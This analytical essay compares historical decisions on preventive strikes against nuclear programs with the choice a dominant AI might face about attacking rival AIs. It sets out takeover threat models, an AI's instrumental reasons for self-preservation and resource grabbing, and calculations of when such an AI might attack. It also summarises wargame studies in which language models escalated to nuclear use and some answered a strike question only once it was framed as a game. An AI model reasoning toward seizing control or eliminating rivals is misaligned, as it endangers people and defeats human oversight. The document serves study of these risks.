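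The six-month estimate starts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so it doesn't predict when Iran will have one. On October 27, 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites (Associated Press, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). The attacks may have frightened Iran's leaders out of trying. But American intelligence and the IAEA say that Iran stopped working on a warhead in 2003, so it might not have built a bomb in these seventeen months even without the attacks.

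Grossi's statement also covers only the sites the attackers hit. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that six days later the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors, who have not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

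Another site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, worries outside analysts. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb it. The strikes on Iran destroyed a lot of equipment but left foreign governments knowing less about what remains. Iraq's program likewise became harder to follow after the strike on Osiraq.

Supporters of the attacks have two good replies. The first is that Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which Albright argues has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. The second is that a country willing to keep attacking can turn a short delay into a long one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials say Iran's air defenses are now weaker, so it would be easier to attack again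 if Iran rushed to build a bomb.

But each new attack causes new problems. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might answer a strike by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2026 it choked off traffic through the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported in late August that the war was draining American military stocks and political support. The attacks also haven't made Iran more willing to compromise. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that American intelligence analysts thought in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position.

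The Iranian case most resembles China in September 1964, when an attacker could have destroyed the enrichment plant but not the uranium that had already left it. It is less useful for judging a strike on Kahuta in 1981, because Pakistan did not yet have a stockpile to hide.

### Whether declining was a mistake

A critic of restraint could point out that North Korea had at most one or two bombs in 1994 and has about 60 warheads now. Iraq and Syria did not go to war with Israel when it destroyed their reactors, and North Korea's leaders knew that a war would probably destroy their government. They might have accepted the loss of Yongbyon without going to war, as Ashton Carter hoped.

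On this view, American officials feared a war and gave too little weight to the danger of a North Korean arsenal, which still seemed distant. The arsenal creates a risk of nuclear war every year it exists, and even a small yearly risk adds up over thirty or forty years. If an attack in 1994 had a fair chance of ending the program, it could have been worth a considerable risk of war.

This argument is weakest on the chance that a strike would have ended the program. An attack would have delayed the program for a limited number of years, and North Korea would have used that time to look for a safer way to build a bomb. A. Q. Khan's centrifuges were one such way, and a strike on Yongbyon would not have stopped him from selling them. The freeze probably delayed North Korea's plutonium program for as long as an attack would have.

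Iraq and Syria are also poor guides to how North Korea would have reacted. Neither could threaten Israel with anything like North Korea's artillery near Seoul, and Iraq was already at war with Iran. American officials could find out whether North Korea would hold back only by attacking, which would have put millions of people in Seoul at risk.

If Washington made a serious mistake, it was more likely in 2002 and 2003, when George W. Bush's administration failed to find a deal or threat that would keep North Korea's fuel rods under seal. That failure does not show that Clinton should have attacked in 1994.

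The best case for a strike is an Indian attack on Kahuta in late 1981. Pakistan had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb, it would probably have needed several years to replace the centrifuges, and its F-16s had not arrived. Khan's associates made their first known sale to Iran in 1987. If Kahuta had been in ruins for much of the time before that, Khan might have needed every part he could buy, and his designs would have looked less attractive to customers.

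Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea spread the danger far beyond the region. But India had no reason to count most of this harm when it decided whether to attack. It would have suffered the retaliation, while much of the benefit would have gone to Israel, the United States and South Korea. The United States had wider interests at stake, but it was about to give Pakistan large amounts of aid for the Afghan war. A strike might therefore have done more good than harm for the world as a whole, even though neither government wanted to make one.

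This argument depends heavily on hindsight, because nobody in 1981 could have known that Khan would sell centrifuges to several countries. Bombing the plant also might not have stopped the sales, because Khan would still have had his drawings to sell. A raid might even have made Pakistan more willing to help other enemies of Israel, especially if Israeli pilots had taken part.

Centrifuge technology was also available from other suppliers. Iraq got it from West Germany in the 1980s, as Reiter notes, and Iran might have done the same. An Indian raid could only have slowed the spread of centrifuges, and it would have carried a high risk of war between two countries with nearly 800 million people. Stopping Khan before he left the Netherlands in 1975, or controlling exports of inverters a few years earlier, would have been more likely to succeed and would have cost almost nothing.

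The case for a strike is weakest for China, where an attack in September 1964 would have come too late to prevent the first bomb. A delay of a few years in the 1960s would have made little difference to the size of China's arsenal today. Less than eight years after China's first test, Nixon went to Beijing to seek help against the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders would have been much less likely to receive him if the United States had bombed their country in 1964.

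## Which of these constraints would hold back a dominant AI

Governments decided against these strikes mostly because they feared a war, and Washington also wanted to keep Pakistan as a partner. A dominant AI, which human institutions could no longer overrule by force, might face a similar choice but have very different things to lose.

No AI system is dominant today. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Misalignment is when an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers, who work at the AI evaluation organization METR, agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They relied entirely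 on the company's own report.

That reassurance will weaken as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research and development.

### Why an AI might want no rivals

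The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that very different final goals tend to require the same intermediate ones. Whatever a capable AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged and acquires more resources. It can pursue these intermediate goals without hating people or enjoying power. Saying that such a system "wants" something means only that it reliably chooses actions that lead to it.

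People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could presumably build another, possibly with different goals. The second might compete with the first for energy and materials, or try to shut it down. An AI that already had the upper hand would then have a reason to stop a rival that was still being developed, just as a state might start a preventive war to stop a rival from growing stronger.

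Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a comparison. In theory, the United States could have made it permanent by threatening to destroy any other country's program. Bostrom called a lead that large a "decisive strategic advantage" and suggested that people might not exploit it because they are content with less than total control, follow moral rules, feel unsure of the outcome, or worry that some of their own colleagues would seize power. He thought an AI might have fewer of these inhibitions.

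Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to wipe out humanity, and they suggest that one motive might be to stop people from building a second one. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, this forecast assumes that AI can go far beyond human abilities, that it is very likely to pursue goals, and that with anything like today's methods those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.

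The argument about rivals also depends on the AI having long-term goals. A system whose only goal was to finish a task by Friday would have no reason to stop a rival from being built next year. Even an actor that considers a rival intolerable may not attack it. Kennedy, for example, considered the Chinese bomb intolerable but never ordered a strike.

### Elections, allies and reputation

Domestic politics was never the main reason for restraint in the nuclear cases, and an AI would not face elections. Law and reputation restrain governments largely because other governments can withhold bases, trade or votes at the United Nations, so an AI that nobody could punish might ignore law and reputation.

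Even without the political consequences, the strikes considered in 1964 and 1994 would not have been justified, because on the rough figures used earlier, the expected losses from war alone outweighed the benefit in both cases. But if the United States had also had nothing to lose from war, a strike would have been worthwhile even to remove the nuisance that Robert Johnson described. A dominant AI's restraint would therefore depend mostly on whether it had anything to lose in a conflict with people.

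Allies restrained the United States when it needed something from them, such as South Korea's troops or Pakistan's territory. An AI might similarly need people. The engineers who kept its data centers running could also be the ones who knew how to build a rival, so attacking them would damage the support it relied on. Its position would then be closer to that of the United States toward Pakistan than toward China.

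An AI could also become dominant without open conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind their competitors, until nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Elections and courts might continue, and public opinion could still matter to an AI whose power rested on people's willingness to rely on it. Such an AI would have a good deal to lose by launching an attack that ended this willingness.

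### Hostages and retaliation

North Korean artillery could deter the United States because Americans cared what happened to Seoul. Pakistan's threat to Trombay worked on Indian leaders for the same reason. If a city were destroyed, an AI that placed no value on human life would lose only what it was using there. The same threat might restrain an AI whose training had given it some concern for people, but that AI would be less dangerous to begin with.

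But people might still be able to hurt an AI they could not defeat, as North Korea and Pakistan could hurt stronger enemies. An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. Hendrycks and his coauthors point out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan is central to their production. If a war destroyed the chip factories, the AI might be unable to replace its hardware.

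A dominant AI would probably need human labor too. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably depend on people to function at first. As long as it did, killing them would be self-defeating. This protection may not last, because robots could gradually take over the physical work of running power stations and factories.

An AI would therefore face a different timing problem from India's. India's best opportunity to strike came early, in 1981, before Pakistan received F-16s that it could use to strike back. An AI that still depended on people would have a reason to wait, since each year of automation might make a war less damaging to it. But waiting would also give people more time to build a rival. If the AI needed ten years to become self-sufficient and expected a rival in two, it would have to attack while it was still vulnerable or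 let the rival appear. If it expected the rival in twenty years, it could wait until it was self-sufficient.

### Finding a rival and keeping it from coming back

Incomplete intelligence would hinder any attacker. An AI that could watch every large building and read most communications would miss fewer sites than the CIA did, but it could still misread what it saw, as American analysts misread their photographs of Lanzhou. More photographs of the same kind might not have corrected the mistake.

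The more computing a rival needed, the more visible it would be. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare advanced chips to fissile material because both are physical goods that are hard to make and possible to count. They also think satellites could easily find an undeclared data center. A rival that needed one would be about as easy to detect as a gaseous diffusion plant. If researchers learned to build a comparable system with far fewer chips, the project could become as hard to detect as a hall of centrifuges.

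The knowledge behind a nuclear program or an AI would survive an attack. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands, and an AI model is even easier to copy because its software and "weights" (the numbers that training produces) are computer files. Destroying a data center would delay a rival AI only until its builders found other chips.

The prospect of only a short delay gave governments a reason not to strike, because they were unwilling to do what a longer delay required, such as killing China's nuclear scientists or invading the country. An AI without those scruples might try to keep everyone capable of rebuilding under permanent surveillance or occupation, or kill them, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The chance that a target could rebuild might therefore make a ruthless attacker more violent.

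Permanent control would have its own drawbacks, however. People can learn to build AI from books and from each other, so the AI would have to watch each new generation. It would also have to trust the systems it used to watch them.

### Whether it could live with a rival

Washington could tolerate the Chinese bomb partly because China remained much weaker for a long time. Seventeen years passed between China's first test and its first missile able to reach the continental United States. A dominant AI might have much less time before a rival AI could threaten it, because software can spread and improve faster than a missile force.

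A simple calculation shows what the wait depends on. Suppose the dominant AI starts out *A* times as capable as its rival, and the two grow each year by factors of *g* and *r*. If *r* is larger than *g*, the rival catches up after

ln *A* / ln(*r*/*g*) years.

If a dominant AI starts with ten times a rival's capability and grows by half each year, a rival that doubles each year catches up in about eight years. A rival that triples each year catches up in a little over three. If the dominant AI grows at least as fast as the rival, the rival never catches up. These numbers are only illustrative, because capability is hard to measure on a single scale. But an AI that could use its lead to improve faster would have less to fear from a rival that started later.

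George Rathjens's warning about weak countries with a few bombs applies here, since a much weaker AI might be able to badly damage a stronger one's chips or power supply. But the United States has lived since the 1980s with a China that could destroy American cities. Both countries have had a lot to lose, and two AI systems that depended on vulnerable hardware might restrain each other in the same way.

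Washington also had more than a decade to study how Communist China behaved. A new AI would have no record, and its behavior while weak might not predict what it would do later. The dominant AI might trust a rival more if it could examine the rival's software, although nobody knows whether that would reliably reveal the rival's goals.

### The case for expecting restraint

The argument that a dominant AI would attack potential rivals may be wrong. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book call its thesis unproven. They ask how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. If developers learn to align AI in time, the motive to attack may never arise. Even if they don't, an AI could have good reasons to leave people alone.

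Caution is one reason a dominant AI might hold back, since it would have a great deal to lose from an attack that went wrong. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of keeping its position if it does nothing, and a successful attack would raise this to 99 percent. If the attack also had a one-in-ten chance of ending in the AI's destruction, attacking would lower its overall chance to about 89 percent. An attack would improve its chances only if the risk of destruction were below about 4 percent. India's air force thought it could destroy Kahuta, but India still preferred a Pakistani bomb to the war that might follow.

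An AI might also be satisfied with far less than control of the world. Bostrom thought people are often like this, and training might produce an AI that is too. Such a system would gain little from eliminating a small threat, so it would have no reason to take a large risk to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system with many goals would still want more if just one of them had no natural limit. That is possible, but it depends on what goals training produces, and nobody has tested the claim on a superintelligence.

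The dominant AI may not be a single agent. It could be thousands of copies of one model working for different companies, or several models from different developers that people can no longer control. Each might see the others as its main rivals. The group would need to agree on an attack, and its members might fear what the strongest of them would do once people were out of the way, so alliances would again be a constraint. But one faction might still attack to gain an advantage over another.

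Even a unified AI that wanted to build a more capable version of itself would have to make sure the new system shared its goals, a problem human developers have not solved. Its safest course might be to slow AI development, and many people would want the same. In that case, the AI and human governments would have something to bargain over.

War destroys things, so there is usually a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose an AI is 99 percent certain to win a war for control of the world's resources, but expects to lose 2 percent of them in the fighting. On average it would end up with 97 percent. It should therefore accept a settlement that leaves people 2 percent, and people should prefer that to a 1 percent chance of winning a ruinous war. The Agreed Framework and the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan show that enemies can make such bargains without trusting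 each other.

The bargain would be hard to keep. People would have to promise not to build a rival, and the AI would need a way to check, which Reagan's officials lacked for Zia's limit on enrichment. An AI that could inspect every large data center might solve that problem. But people would also need to trust the AI, and little would stop an AI that no one can overrule from breaking its word. A settlement would be most stable while each side could still hurt the other.

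An AI could also misjudge its own strength. It might underestimate how many people would resist, or overestimate how long its hardware would last without people. Recognizing this uncertainty would give it another reason to wait. Otherwise, it might attack too early and lose, still doing terrible harm to people. Better reasoning would reduce such mistakes, but an AI would have no earlier war against humanity to learn from.

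The nuclear cases are weak evidence for either prediction. They involve a few governments whose leaders feared death, had political careers and shared their humanity with the people they might have killed. An AI might lack all of this, or it might have learned human caution from the human writing in its training data. The evidence that carries over best is mostly about the situation these governments faced. Would-be attackers had trouble finding everything they would need to destroy, the targets could rebuild, and the weaker side could often do serious harm before it lost.

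### Sabotage between states

Governments might attack one another's AI projects long before any AI was dominant. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his coauthors, both technology executives, think this threat already exists. If one country tried to build superintelligence alone, it would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a country that expected this would not start. The three call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They cite American interest in crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s as a precedent for preventive thinking.

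These cases only partly support Hendrycks and his coauthors, who write that states "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races for a monopoly. The United States let China test a bomb in 1964, and India let Pakistan build one. Hendrycks and his coauthors could reply that superintelligence would threaten a country's survival in a way that a few Chinese bombs did not. They also expect states to prefer covert sabotage to bombing. Sabotage should carry less risk of war, which would make action more likely than it was in 1964. But Perry thought the North Korean program was too dangerous to accept, and the Clinton administration still ended up negotiating.

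Sabotage also has to work. A country that slowed a rival by only a few months would have to sabotage it again, and might not learn how much damage it had done. Hendrycks and his coauthors think AI projects are easy to penetrate and large data centers are very hard to defend. If they are right, sabotage could succeed more often than the attempts to block Khan's purchases did.

The standoff would be stable only if each country knew roughly how far the others had got. A mistake like the one American analysts made about China could lead a government to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections and clear warnings about which steps would provoke which responses. It also proposes building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. But that might also make leaders more willing to order an attack. Kahuta was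 protected partly because a reprisal against Trombay would have endangered the people of Bombay.

The three do not expect the standoff to last decades. They hope it will delay superintelligence, prevent many of the ways people could lose control of AI, and give governments a reason to accept inspections.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one it announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally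 the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The table shows how often each model reached each level. The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one appearance changes a figure by about seven points.

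| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose one of the three all-out attacks deliberately. The other two were accidents in which GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the program turned it into full nuclear war.

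The risk of retaliation did little to restrain the models in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves, which included threats as well as attacks. But the models lost nothing when an imaginary city was destroyed, so the games are weak evidence of how an AI would act if its own chips and power supply were at risk.

Some of the games set a rising power against a declining one, the classic setting for preventive war. In all of these, Payne found players reasoning that they should act before the balance of power shifted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenario's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

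Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but in only 17 percent of the others. Payne suspects that safety training had made the model less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this. He can't prove it, and the deadline games also had different scenarios. India faced a kind of deadline in 1981 and let it pass without attacking.

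In one twelve-turn game, the leading player also misjudged its own strength. Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

A larger experiment found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In 25 of the scenarios, a model had to recommend how strongly one country should intervene against another's nuclear program. Of all the scenarios in these experiments, these 25 come closest to the choices of 1964 and 1994.

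Every model recommended a middle course in most of its answers. DeepSeek chose the most forceful option most often, in 9 percent of its answers. Claude almost never chose it and recommended no intervention 48 percent of the time. All these prompts stated that the situation threatened the country's survival, so the models were not restrained merely because the stakes looked low. But when the researchers asked the same question five times, they got the same answer every time for only 63 percent of the prompts.

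In the benchmark's separate crisis escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and in Payne's games it used them in 64 percent of its appearances. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. A 2 percent chance on each of 16 turns, about the average game length, adds up to 28 percent over the whole game. The rest probably comes from the setting. Payne had models try to win a crisis that grew worse over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision.

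Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier wargame of a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. All these experiments also used models older than the best now available.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) tested nine models in a game where two invented countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. If that country launches them, it destroys the other and wins. The main result was that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The language changes neither side's strength nor the reward for attacking, so these models' restraint did not come only from weighing gains and losses.

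The rules also make a launch look attractive, because it guarantees victory and the other country cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.
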